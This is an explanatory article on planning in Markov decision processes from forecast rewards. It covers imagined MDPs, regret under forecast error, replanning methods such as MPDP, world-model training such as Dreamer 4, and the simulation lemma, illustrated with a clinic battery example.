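# Planning on forecast rewards: imagined MDPs, model mismatch and the safety risks

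## What are a preview reward function and an imagined MDP?

Planning on forecast rewards is a way to make a series of decisions when the payoffs change over time and a forecast of them is available. The planner, usually a computer program, uses the forecast, called the *preview reward function*, to build a simulated decision problem, called the *imagined MDP*. MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The planner works out the best course of action in the imagined MDP and then acts in the real environment, where the payoffs may differ.

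Many industries already have forecasts that could serve this purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples: energy-storage operators use predictions of electricity prices and renewable output, portfolio managers use signals about coming market conditions, and transport systems use predicted traffic and demand. A wrong forecast usually reduces the planner's return. It can also lead to physical harm if the action that looked best under the forecast uses up a reserve or leaves too little room for error.

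### States, actions and policies

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of each next state after the planner takes an action in the current state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

For example, a clinic might have a battery that holds one unit of charge. The clinic can sell the unit once, in any of three hours, or keep it as backup. The state is whether the battery is full or empty, and the actions are to sell or to hold. Selling empties the battery and holding leaves it full, so the transitions are deterministic. The reward is the price in the hour when the clinic sells, and zero in every other hour.

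A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state and time, such as "hold in hour one, sell in hour two". Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects. Papers on long-running problems often use discounting, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The clinic's problem lasts only three hours, so it doesn't need discounting. The planning horizon is the number of future steps the planner takes into account. With a horizon of one hour, the clinic would sell immediately, because any price is better than nothing.

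### Rewards that change over time

A textbook MDP has the same reward function at every step, which is no use for electricity. In a time-varying MDP the rewards or the transition probabilities change from step to step. Musavi and Ornik (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, T, \{P_t\}, \{r_t\}),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, $T$ is the number of steps, $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ at time $t$, and $r_t(s,a)$ is the reward for that action. A planner that knew all of this could find the best policy by working backwards from the end with the Bellman recursion:

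$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big], \qquad V_T = 0.$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the best expected return still obtainable from state $s$ at time $t$. For each action, the planner considers both the immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) point out in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* that the best policy in such a problem generally changes with time, and that an agent that goes through the period only once cannot return to an earlier time to try something else.

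The early work on changing rewards gave the agent no forecast. *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004) lets the reward function change at every step, possibly under an adversary's control, while the transitions stay fixed. *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* (Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, 2009) builds on that model and specifies the order of events. At each step, the environment picks a reward function, and the agent sees its state and acts. The agent learns the whole reward function only after acting, including the rewards for actions it didn't take.

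Both papers measured the agent's performance by its regret. Strictly, regret is the return of the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the real MDP, minus the return the agent obtained. The early papers used an easier benchmark, the best *stationary* policy, which applies the same rule at every step. Yu and colleagues proved that an agent can bring its average regret against that benchmark down to zero over time if the environment is "oblivious", meaning that the rewards do not respond to what the agent does. They justified this assumption partly on the grounds that one agent among many has little effect on commodity prices or traffic. The clinic relies on it too, since one unit of charge will not change the price of electricity.

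A stationary benchmark is a weak test when rewards swing widely. Li and Li, in *Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes in Nonstationary Environments*, gave the example of a data centre that should switch off servers when the electricity price jumps, which a stationary policy cannot do. They instead used dynamic regret, which measures how far the agent falls short of the best sequence of changing policies. They found that when rewards change drastically, no algorithm that sees only past rewards can keep its dynamic regret from growing in proportion to the length of the run. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives better guarantees for episodic problems when the agent can anticipate the environment.

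### The preview and the problem built from it

A preview gives the agent some information about the rewards before it acts. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) uses $\hat r_{t+\ell \mid t}(s,a)$ for the forecast, made at time $t$, of the reward that action $a$ will earn in state $s$ after $\ell$ more steps. Where the time of the forecast is obvious, $\hat r_t$ is enough. The realised reward, which the agent actually receives, is $r_t$.

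The imagined MDP keeps the states and actions of the real one and puts forecasts in place of the rest:

$$\hat{\mathcal{M}} = (S, A, k, \{\hat P_t\}, \{\hat r_t\}),$$

with $k$ the planning horizon. If the planner already knows the transitions, $\hat P_t$ is simply $P_t$. The planner then solves $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$ as though it were real. For the clinic the prices are these:

| Hour | Preview price $\hat r_t$ | Realised price $r_t$ |
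|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 |

The clinic works backwards through the preview, in which a full battery is worth 50 in hour three. In hour two it can take 30 or wait for 50, so it waits, and in hour one it waits again. It then sells in hour three and gets 10 instead of 50. The best sale would have earned 30 in hour two, so the regret is 20.

The previewed 50 plays no part in that subtraction. The planner uses the preview to choose its action, but its return comes from the real prices. *LiFT-MPC*, a paper on battery storage (Yi and Lestas, 2026), makes the same separation in its equations. The benchmark's return must also come from the real prices, and *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (Polatov and Sabag, 2026) treats this use of the same realised sequence for both returns as the defining feature of its regret measure. The clinic therefore earns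 40 less than it expected, but its regret is only 20. If hour three had paid 30, the preview would still have been wrong by 20, but the regret would have been zero. Regret also depends on the choice of benchmark. A stationary policy that does not randomise can only sell at the first opportunity, for 20, or never sell, and compared with the better of these the clinic's regret is 10.

The word "imagined" comes from machine learning. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced Dreamer, a system that learns a model of its environment. The model's predicted states and rewards form an MDP of their own. Dreamer starts imaginary trajectories from states it has actually encountered and adjusts its policy to maximise the "imagined rewards" along them. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1990 design, and writes $\hat{\mathcal{M}}$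 for the MDP in which learned rewards and dynamics replace the real ones. These methods don't require the rewards to change over time. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas. Its "MDP forecaster" predicts the rewards and transitions of the next episode, and the agent trains its policy inside the predicted MDP until that episode begins.

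A planner can use the imagined MDP to compute its next action directly or to train a policy for use in the real environment. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that in direct planning a bad prediction affects the action the planner is about to take, while in training it spreads through updates to the policy and its value estimates.

### One set-up under several names

No single term covers all of this work. Control engineers speak of a "preview", usually of future costs to minimise rather than rewards to maximise. *Online Learning for Predictive Control with Provable Regret Guarantees* (2021) uses the word this way and lists robotics, energy systems and data centres as areas where previews exist. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, prefer "lookahead" or "predictions"; Polatov and Sabag use "lookahead" and "preview"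 for the same thing. Engineers use "model predictive control" or "receding-horizon control" for planning over a short horizon, taking the first action and planning again. "Non-stationary MDP" generally means the same as "time-varying MDP".

Other papers use some of the same terms and symbols with different meanings. Lu and colleagues observe that "lookahead" in much of the planning literature means only that the algorithm searches several steps deep, with no information about what will really happen. Li and Li also use $\hat r_t$, but for a weighted average of past rewards that gives recent ones more weight and contains no information about the future.

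### Actual rewards and average rewards

A preview can forecast either the reward that will actually occur or the average of the possible rewards. Suppose the price in hour three is equally likely to be 10 or 90. The average is 50, so a planner that forecasts an average of 50 has made no error. Waiting was the right decision, and a price of 10 is bad luck. The clinic has no regret against a benchmark that uses only the true averages, but it has a regret of 20 against one that uses the actual price. The clinic's preview of 50, however, is a forecast of the actual price, so it is wrong.

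Merlis, Baudry and Perchet (2024), in *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an agent can gain by seeing actual rewards some steps ahead instead of knowing only the expected reward of each action. The lookahead may be short, as when a driver sees the traffic at the next junction, or longer, as when a ride-share driver sees passengers further along the route. A traveller may even learn the destination, where all the reward lies, before setting out. The advantage of lookahead is greatest when rewards are very large and very rare. Suppose the clinic's price were 300 with probability one in ten and zero otherwise, independently in each hour. A planner that knew only the average price could expect to earn 30. A planner that saw the actual prices in advance would sell at 300 whenever any hour offered it, which happens 27 percent of the time, and could expect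 to earn about 81.

Their analysis assumes that what the agent sees is correct. Real forecasts are seldom that accurate, and their accuracy varies with how far ahead they look. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (2026) develops its theory for perfect lookahead, then tests the method on a wind farm with a battery, where the controller sees the current price exactly and has noisy predictions for up to three steps ahead. The clinic would gain little from seeing the current price exactly, because by the time it sees the price of 10, it can no longer sell at 30.

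### Forecasts from outside and forecasts from past data

A preview may come from an outside source, such as a weather service or a published price forecast, or the planner may produce it from past data. This difference matters a great deal to Zhang and colleagues. They argue that past data cannot accurately reflect a future that differs from it, so methods that learn from the past usually need a limit on the total change in the environment. An outside forecast can add information that the past data lacks. Their method needs no limit on total change, though its guarantee still depends on the forecasts' accuracy.

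Lee and colleagues' system uses a learned forecaster. In their main example, a robot has to reach a box that keeps moving. The system uses the last several noisy observations of whatever is changing, here the box's position, to predict its next value, and then predicts the rewards from that value. This works to the extent that the box keeps moving as it has before.

A preview can also combine the two sources. Yi and Lestas start from a numerical forecast of electricity prices and add a correction based on news, because outages and extreme weather can strongly affect prices and are often reported in text. Other planners have no forecast. Lecarpentier and Rachelson study a planner with a "snapshot", an exact model of the environment as it is now. The planner knows a limit on how fast the environment can change, but nothing else about how it will change. Using a snapshot as a preview means assuming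 that every later hour will be like the current one. If the clinic saw a price of 20 in hour one, it would expect the same price in every later hour and have no reason to wait or to hurry.

### Where the mismatch can sit

Any difference between the imagined MDP and the real one is a mismatch, and it can lie in the rewards, in the transitions or in the safety costs. For the rewards and transitions, Zhang and colleagues define the error by two bounds that hold for every state and action:

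$$|\hat r_{t+\ell\mid t}(s,a) - r_{t+\ell}(s,a)| < \epsilon_\ell, \qquad \|\hat P_{t+\ell\mid t}(\cdot\mid s,a) - P_{t+\ell}(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_{TV} < \delta_\ell.$$

The second expression uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. Both bounds have the subscript $\ell$ because forecasts tend to be worse further ahead.

The clinic's reward error is 40, the difference between the previewed and realised prices in hour three. If the state includes whether the mains supply is on, there is also a transition error. The forecast chance of a power cut in the evening is 1 percent and the real chance is 10 percent, so the total variation distance is 0.09.

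Many papers study one of these errors and assume the other is absent, so their results may not fully apply to a planner who faces both. In Yi and Lestas's model, the controller knows exactly how the battery responds, and only the price can be wrong. Musavi and Ornik instead assume that the agent knows the rewards and has to estimate the transitions. Timor and colleagues allow both errors and give each its own term in their bound on the lost return.

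A safety cost measures harm and is kept separate from reward, so that a high reward cannot offset a collision. In a constrained MDP, the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c_t(s_t,a_t)\big] \le d$, where $c_t(s,a)$ is the safety cost and $d$ is a set limit. A planner that works ahead also needs a forecast of the safety cost, $\hat c_t$, which can be wrong even when the reward forecast is right. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) treats the general case, in which rewards, constraints and transitions may all change from one episode to the next.

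*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of forecasting safety in driving. The designers give the agent the goal of avoiding collisions but no exact rule for doing so. The agent learns how its clearance (the distance to the nearest obstacle compared with a safe distance for its speed) depends on conditions such as traffic density. Before the next episode, it forecasts the conditions and adjusts its constraint. If it forecasts light traffic and meets heavy traffic, the constraint will be wrong even if every reward is exactly as predicted.

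For the clinic, the safety cost is critical demand that goes unserved in a power cut. The clinic could be right about the price and the chance of a cut and still misjudge how much electricity its patients will need that evening. Regret here counts only the money from the sale. The clinic's regret of 20 comes entirely from the price forecast and would be the same if the outage forecast had been correct.

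## How does a planner learn a policy from a forecast?

The clinic lost money partly because it worked out a policy from the preview in hour one and followed it to the end. A planner can instead recalculate its policy at every step, train a policy in a simulation before the period begins, or train a policy that takes each new forecast as an input. These methods differ in how much computing they need and in how late a new forecast can still change an action.

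### Planning again at every step

Model Predictive Dynamical Programming (MPDP), the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, repeats a short loop:

1. Get forecasts of the rewards and transitions for the current step and the next $k$ steps.
2. Work backwards through the forecasts to find the best action in the current state.
3. Take that action and discard the rest of the plan.
4. Observe the new state, get new forecasts and start again.

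The backward calculation is the Bellman recursion with forecasts in place of the real rewards and transitions:

$$\hat V_{t+\ell\mid t}(s)=\max_a\Big[\hat r_{t+\ell\mid t}(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_{t+\ell\mid t}(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{t+\ell+1\mid t}(s')\Big],\qquad \hat V_{t+k+1\mid t}=0.$$

The planner starts at $\ell=k$ and works back to $\ell=0$. The action that gives the maximum at $\ell=0$ is the one it takes.

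Suppose that in hour two the clinic receives a new forecast, which lowers the hour-three price from 50 to 25. Its two calculations look like this:

| | Planning in hour 1 | Planning in hour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a full battery in hour 3 | 50 | 25 |
| Value of a full battery in hour 2 | max(30, 50) = 50 | max(30, 25) = 30 |
| Value of a full battery in hour 1 | max(20, 50) = 50 | |
| Action now | hold | sell |

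Without replanning, the clinic holds twice and sells for 10. If it replans, it sells for 30 in hour two and its regret is zero. The new forecast is still wrong by 15, since the actual price in hour three is 10, but any forecast below 30 would have led to the same sale.

Replanning cannot undo an action. If the price in hour one had been 40, the clinic would still have held the battery to wait for 50. After the new forecast arrived, its best option would have been to sell for 30, with a regret of 10.

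MPDP is a form of model predictive control (MPC). *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets out three simplifications that lead from an MDP to the usual form of MPC. First, the planner limits the problem to a finite horizon and adds a terminal value to represent everything that happens later. Second, it chooses a fixed sequence of actions instead of a policy. Third, it replaces the range of possible futures with a single predicted one. MPDP makes only the first simplification and sets the terminal value to zero, so it gives no value to energy left in a battery at the end of the window.

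The other two simplifications save computing time but can change which action the planner chooses. Suppose the clinic can sell now for 35. In hour two the price is equally likely to be 10 or 50, and in hour three it will be 30. With a policy, the clinic can sell in hour two if the price is 50 and otherwise wait until hour three. This earns 40 on average, so the clinic should hold. A fixed plan sets the hour of sale in advance. Selling in either later hour then earns 30 on average, so a planner that considers only fixed plans sells now for 35.

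*Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* (2026) compares several planners of this kind for home batteries with solar panels. Each planner measures the battery's charge, solves its look-ahead problem, and carries out the first decision, adjusting it if the battery cannot follow the plan exactly. One planner uses the average forecast, and another uses 100 scenarios, which capture some of the uncertainty that a single forecast leaves out.

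For problems with a modest number of states, MPDP's loop is simple and needs no training. Zhang and colleagues prove that with exact forecasts, MPDP's regret falls exponentially as the window grows, if the effects of a mistake fade over time.

### Training a policy for the next episode

Working backwards through every state is impractical for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. The robot's planner can instead train a policy in advance, inside a forecast of the MDP it is about to enter. Lee and colleagues do this with ProST (Proactively Synchronizing Tempo).

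ProST first predicts whatever is changing, such as the position of the moving box, and then the rewards and transitions that go with it. It assumes that this one parameter, $o$, accounts for all the change in the environment. (The parameter can have several components.) If $\tilde o_k$ is the noisy observation at the end of episode $k$, $f$ is a forecaster that uses the last $w$ observations, and $g$ is a model of the rewards and transitions, the two stages are

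$$\hat o_{k+1}=f(\tilde o_{k-w+1},\dots,\tilde o_k),\qquad \big(\hat r_{k+1}(s,a),\,\hat P_{k+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)=g(s,a,\hat o_{k+1}).$$

The subscripts count episodes, not steps. $f$ uses only recent observations, while $g$ learns from all earlier episodes. This makes sense if the box moves but the reward for reaching it stays the same.

If each of the clinic's days were an episode, $o$ could be the evening price. After evening prices of 35, 40 and 45, a forecaster that continued the trend would predict 50. The model $g$ would turn this forecast into a reward of 50 for selling in hour three, and the clinic would train its policy on simulated days with that reward.

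The real environment keeps changing while the agent trains, so ProST also has to set how long training lasts. In the version that Lee and colleagues analyse mathematically, the forecast rewards include a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. This deliberately makes some forecast rewards too high, to encourage exploration.

A version of ProST for larger problems uses ARIMA, a standard time-series method, for $f$ and a group of neural networks for $g$. The tests used three simulated robots and multiplied the reward for forward movement by a factor that changed over time. For each robot, the factor followed sine waves of different speeds in five settings and real data in two more. ProST had a higher average return in 19 of the 21 settings than MBPO, a method that also trains its policy in a learned model but doesn't forecast how the environment will change. In the other two, ProST's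 return was lower by a very small amount. On the Swimmer robot with the fastest sine wave, ProST scored 2.81 and MBPO scored 0.10.

This is fair evidence that forecasting helps when change is regular, but many of the differences were small, and a sine wave is easy for a time-series method to forecast. Electricity prices during an outage would be a harder test.

### Training in a learned simulator

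ProST needs a changing quantity to observe and extrapolate. *Training in imagination*, the method behind Dreamer, is more general. The agent practises in a learned simulator, called a world model, and a learned reward model scores the results. The agent does not interact with the real environment while it updates its policy.

Timor and colleagues describe how the method developed. Dyna (1990) alternated between real experience and imagined experience from a learned model. MBPO (2019) supplemented policy training with short imagined trajectories. Dreamer 3 handled many different control tasks with the same settings. In May 2026, Timor and colleagues still counted Dreamer 3 and its successor, Dreamer 4, among the state of the art.

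Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4 and taught it to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent never touched the game during training, which had three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The system learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards, which come from events in the recordings such as obtaining an item.
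3. The policy practises in the world model. Each imagined trajectory starts from a recorded situation, and the reward model scores it.

During the third phase, the world model and reward model do not change. Only the policy and a value estimate continue to learn. The value estimate predicts the discounted rewards that will follow, including those beyond the end of the imagined trajectory. It learns from targets of the form

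$$R_t^\lambda=\hat r_t+\gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\hat v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big],$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat v_t$ is the current value estimate, and $c_t$ is zero if the task has ended and one otherwise. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on the imagined rewards further along the trajectory and how much on the value estimate. No real reward appears anywhere in the formula.

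Two design choices limit the risk that the policy will exploit errors in its simulator. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one learned by imitating the human players. The researchers also trained the world model's predictions only on ordinary play, without the extra successful clips used for imitation, because a model trained on too many successes might generate over-optimistic futures.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of 1,000 one-hour games and obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without any practice in the game. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the players made the pickaxe in 11 percent of games. Human players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model tested. But Dreamer 4's world model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and items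 in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that this world model is slower to sample from than those of earlier Dreamers.

The results show that an agent can learn a long task entirely from imagined rewards, but not that it could adapt to rewards that change over time. A diamond in Minecraft earns the same reward in every game, so the reward model only has to detect when the agent has obtained one. A simulator of an electricity market would also have to predict what the same sale would earn tomorrow, so it would need a forecast as an input, like the $\hat o_{k+1}$ that ProST gives to $g$.

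### Putting the forecast into the state

A planner can also train one policy for many possible forecasts. The policy is then a rule $\pi(s_t,c_t)$, where $s_t$ is the ordinary state and $c_t$ is the set of forecasts available at time $t$. When the forecasts change, the policy can choose a different action without retraining.

The forecast can be a single number. *The Value of Perfect Endpoint Forecasts for Offshore-Wind Thermal Firming* (2026) studies a wind farm with a thermal power plant as backup. Without a forecast, the state is the thermal plant's output level and the net demand. The forecast adds the net demand a fixed number of hours ahead and changes nothing else in the model. In *Towards Sustainable Hydrogen Systems* (2026), a learned policy gets 36 numbers, which are hourly forecasts of three quantities over the next twelve hours. An MPC planner gets the same forecasts, so the comparison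 between the two depends on how they use them. The forecast noise grows with how far ahead the forecast looks, and by the twelfth hour it is a little over three times its base level.

With this method, the policy can learn how much to rely on a forecast. Suppose the clinic's preview showed 50 for hour three on some days, and the actual price was 50 on 40 percent of those days and 10 on the rest. The average is 26, so a policy trained on those days would learn to sell for 30 in hour two. MPDP would assume the price will be 50 and wait, unless someone corrected the forecast first.

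The policy needs training examples in which the forecasts go wrong in realistic ways, because if every forecast in the simulator were correct, the policy would learn to trust them all. The designers therefore need a model of how forecasts change as well as a model of the environment. A common assumption is that the current forecast equals the average of the forecasts that might replace it, so nobody can predict the direction of the next revision.

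*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) measures the benefit of an updated forecast in a simulated two-stage problem. Policies that kept the original rough forecast had a mean return of 2,095, and policies with the updated one had 2,381, a gain of roughly 14 percent. With a second way of structuring the problem, the figures were 2,160 and 2,514, a gain of roughly 16 percent. These gains compare separately trained policies, so they do not show how one finished policy would react if its forecasts became worse. The researchers chose the updated forecast's accuracy, 80 percent, after trying several levels on the same test problems, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit.

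#### Why the number of states explodes

Each forecast price multiplies the number of possible states. If the clinic rounds prices to ten levels, a three-hour window has 1,000 possible contents. The battery can be full or empty, which doubles this to 2,000 states. A 24-hour window gives $2\times10^{24}$ states, too many to list in a table.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows how this growth increases computing time. Its example is a battery whose operator faces changing wind, prices and demand, with each variable divided into seven levels. Backward calculation, which was only approximate at this coarse resolution, took 37 seconds with three state variables and 318 seconds with four. If the trend continued, six would take 6.6 hours. A forecast would enlarge the table in the same way, although the extra variables in this example were not forecasts. Three reinforcement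 learning methods, which do not fill in the whole table, trained in under a minute at every size, though fast training does not guarantee a good policy.

Forecasts of transitions are even larger, because the planner has to record where every sequence of actions would lead. In *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2025) represent the enlarged state as a tree of future states. With ten ordinary states, two actions and three steps of look-ahead, the tree has 15 entries and up to $10^{15}$ possible contents. They prove that a planner can find the best policy efficiently when it sees one step ahead, but that the problem is NP-hard with two or more steps, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

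In the proof, an agent can wait until its look-ahead shows an attractive set of destinations, then set off and choose the best reward among them once it can see the rewards. The difficulty comes from deciding which sets are worth setting off for, which requires solving a known hard problem: choosing a fixed number of lotteries so that the best prize among them is as large as possible on average.

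These results concern transitions rather than rewards, and they do not imply that the clinic's problem is hard, since a planner can solve one preview of three prices with a few comparisons. Planning becomes hard when the planner has to allow for all the forecasts it might receive later.

#### Ways around the large table

MPC doesn't need a table of what to do for every possible forecast, because it waits for the actual forecast and solves only the problem that forecast describes. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to adjust the planner's rewards and terminal value, which can make up for some errors in its model.

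With this shortcut, ordinary MPC ignores the benefit of seeing better forecasts later. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching* (2026) constructs a problem in which this omission greatly reduces the return. The agent chooses between a path with one reward at the end and a branching tree with a reward at the end of every branch. In the tree, the agent will be able to look ahead and pick the best branch, but standard MPC evaluates each end point separately and misses that advantage. With $A$ actions and $\ell$ steps of look-ahead, the MPC agent can end up with less than $A^{1-\ell/2}$ of the best possible return, which is one sixteenth for two actions and ten steps. The environment is artificial, and the paper notes that some choice of terminal values would make MPC optimal in it, although the usual ways of calculating terminal values do not find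 that choice.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* combines advance calculation with replanning. Before acting, the planner samples possible forecasts and calculates how much each state would be worth under different combinations of them. To choose an action, it works backwards through the real forecast, using the stored values for the steps beyond it. It takes that action, then replans with the next forecast. For any fixed look-ahead depth $\ell$, this method takes polynomial time to get as close to the best policy as the designer wants. But each pass of the advance calculation takes on the order of $|S||A|N^{\ell+1}$ operations for a sample of $N$ forecasts, so the work grows quickly with depth.

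### Forecasting how well a policy will do

All these methods predict rewards or transitions and then look for a good policy. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) introduces Prognosticator, an algorithm that forecasts a policy's return directly from how well that policy would have done in the past, without modelling the environment.

The agent will not have used a new policy in past episodes, so the algorithm has to estimate its returns from the records of other policies. It does this by reweighting the recorded rewards. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the actions that led to a reward, that reward counts double. For episode $i$, in which the agent used policy $\beta_i$, the estimate is

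$$\hat J_i(\pi)=\sum_t\Big(\prod_{l=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_l\mid s_l)}{\beta_i(a_l\mid s_l)}\Big)\gamma^t r_t .$$

This works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that matters. The algorithm then fits a curve through $\hat J_1(\pi),\dots,\hat J_k(\pi)$ and extends it to the next episode. It can calculate how the forecast changes with the policy's parameters, so it can adjust those parameters step by step to raise the forecast return.

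Suppose the clinic compares two policies over three days. Selling in hour two would have earned 30 each day. Selling in hour three would have earned 50, then 40, then 30. Hour three has the better average, 40, but a straight line through its returns predicts 20 for the fourth day, compared with 30 for hour two, so the clinic should sell in hour two. The straight-line forecast is a weighted sum of the past returns, with weights of $-2/3$, $1/3$ and $4/3$. The first day's weight is negative, so a good result on that day lowers a policy's forecast. Chandak and colleagues observed the same effect in their algorithm, where doing worse on some old data can improve the forecast.

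Prognosticator predicts only one number per policy, however many states the environment has. But it assumes that returns change smoothly and that the agent's actions don't cause the change. A sudden power cut would break the smoothness assumption. Prognosticator also has no obvious way to use a published price forecast, since its only inputs are past episodes.

In Lee and colleagues' robot tests, ProST had a higher return than this method in 17 of the 21 settings. The four exceptions were Swimmer with both sets of real data and the Hopper robot at the two slowest speeds. ProST had a considerable advantage because it received noisy observations of the changing factor, while the other method used only returns. The comparison therefore supports modelling the environment when its source of change is visible, but does not show which approach is better when it is hidden.

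### Which forecast errors can the planner correct?

A policy trained on one forecast keeps that forecast's errors. If the clinic trains its policy on a price of 50 and the state records only the hour and whether the battery is full, the policy cannot respond to news of a lower price. ProST's policy keeps such an error until the episode ends, when the agent can observe what happened and make a new forecast. Prognosticator's policy also stays fixed until the next update. In Dreamer 4, errors in the reward model remain until someone retrains it. The policy receives observations from the real game at every step, so it can react to an unexpected event, but how it reacts still depends on the rewards the model predicted during training.

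More training in the same simulator reduces the effect of only some errors. Timor and colleagues prove that random reward errors that average zero do not bias one standard training method, and that their effect shrinks as the agent uses more imagined trajectories. A systematic error generally biases the method however many trajectories the agent uses.

MPDP can correct a forecast error at the next step if a better forecast arrives before the agent takes an irreversible action. Replanning on the same wrong forecast does not correct the error. *Physical AI* points out that a robot's surroundings can change while its planner is still computing, so the calculation must also be quick enough.

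A policy with the forecast in its state can respond just as quickly, but the weight it gives forecasts is fixed when training ends. If the clinic's price service became less reliable, the policy would still treat a preview of 50 as worth 26 on average. Some systems plan when they make each decision and also learn from experience. *DynamAuction* (2026) gives the example of MuZero, which searches ahead in a learned model before each action. Such a system can revise its plan at every step, but an error in the learned model will affect each new plan until further training corrects it.

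## How much return is lost when realised rewards differ from the preview?

If every reward forecast is within $e$ of the realised reward over $H$ steps, and the planner knows the transitions, its regret is at most $2He$. Later results extend this bound to planners that also have the transitions wrong or can see only part of the period ahead.

### The basic limit

Let $G(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the real MDP and $\hat G(\pi)$ its expected return in the imagined one. The transitions are the same in both, so $\pi$ reaches the same states and takes the same actions with the same probabilities. Only the rewards differ:

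$$G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(r_t(s_t,a_t)-\hat r_t(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Each of the $H$ differences lies between $-e$ and $e$, so the planner misjudges any policy's return by at most $He$.

The planner uses these returns to compare policies. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy on the preview and $\pi^*$ the best in reality. Adding and subtracting their preview returns splits the regret into three parts:

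$$G(\pi^*)-G(\hat\pi)=\big[G(\pi^*)-\hat G(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat G(\pi^*)-\hat G(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat G(\hat\pi)-G(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Each outer bracket compares one policy's real and previewed returns, so neither can exceed $He$. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher previewed return than $\hat\pi$. The regret is therefore at most $2He$.

For the clinic, $\pi^*$ is to sell in hour two and $\hat\pi$ is to sell in hour three:

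| Part of the regret | Meaning | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| $G(\pi^*)-\hat G(\pi^*)$ | How much the preview undervalued selling in hour two | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| $\hat G(\pi^*)-\hat G(\hat\pi)$ | How far hour two trailed hour three on the preview | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| $\hat G(\hat\pi)-G(\hat\pi)$ | How much the preview overvalued selling in hour three | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Total | Regret | 20 |

With $e=40$ and $H=3$, the general limit is 240, twelve times the actual regret of 20. It is this high mostly because it allows for an error of 40 in every hour. The clinic can sell only once and always earns zero for holding, so the preview's estimate of a policy's return can be off by at most 40. This lowers the limit to 80. The forecast for hour two was also exactly right, which lowers the limit to 40. The remaining gap of 20 between this limit and the actual regret is hour three's lead over hour two in the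 preview.

The regret can reach $2He$ in some problems. Suppose the clinic also has solar panels and must choose one of two buyers for their output over the next three hours. The preview shows both buyers paying 20 an hour, but one will pay 30 and the other 10. If the clinic picks the lower-paying buyer, it earns 30 instead of 90, so its regret is 60, or $2\times3\times10$. The regret is this large because the preview shows a tie and its errors run in opposite directions for all three hours.

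Errors that all run in the same direction can be harmless. If the clinic's preview were 40 too high in every hour, it would show prices of 60, 70 and 50. The clinic would sell in hour two and have no regret, although $e$ would still be 40. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) points out that a learned model that is equally wrong about every candidate plan still ranks the plans correctly. In its experiments, the mean squared prediction error varied by a factor of two with no matching difference in plan quality.

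### The simulation lemma

The best-known result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to determine how accurate their algorithm's model had to be. The algorithm learned an unknown, unchanging environment by trying every action many times. If every reward and transition probability in the model is within $\alpha$ of its true value, the model's total reward along any fixed path of $T$ steps is wrong by at most $T\alpha$, which is $He$ in different symbols.

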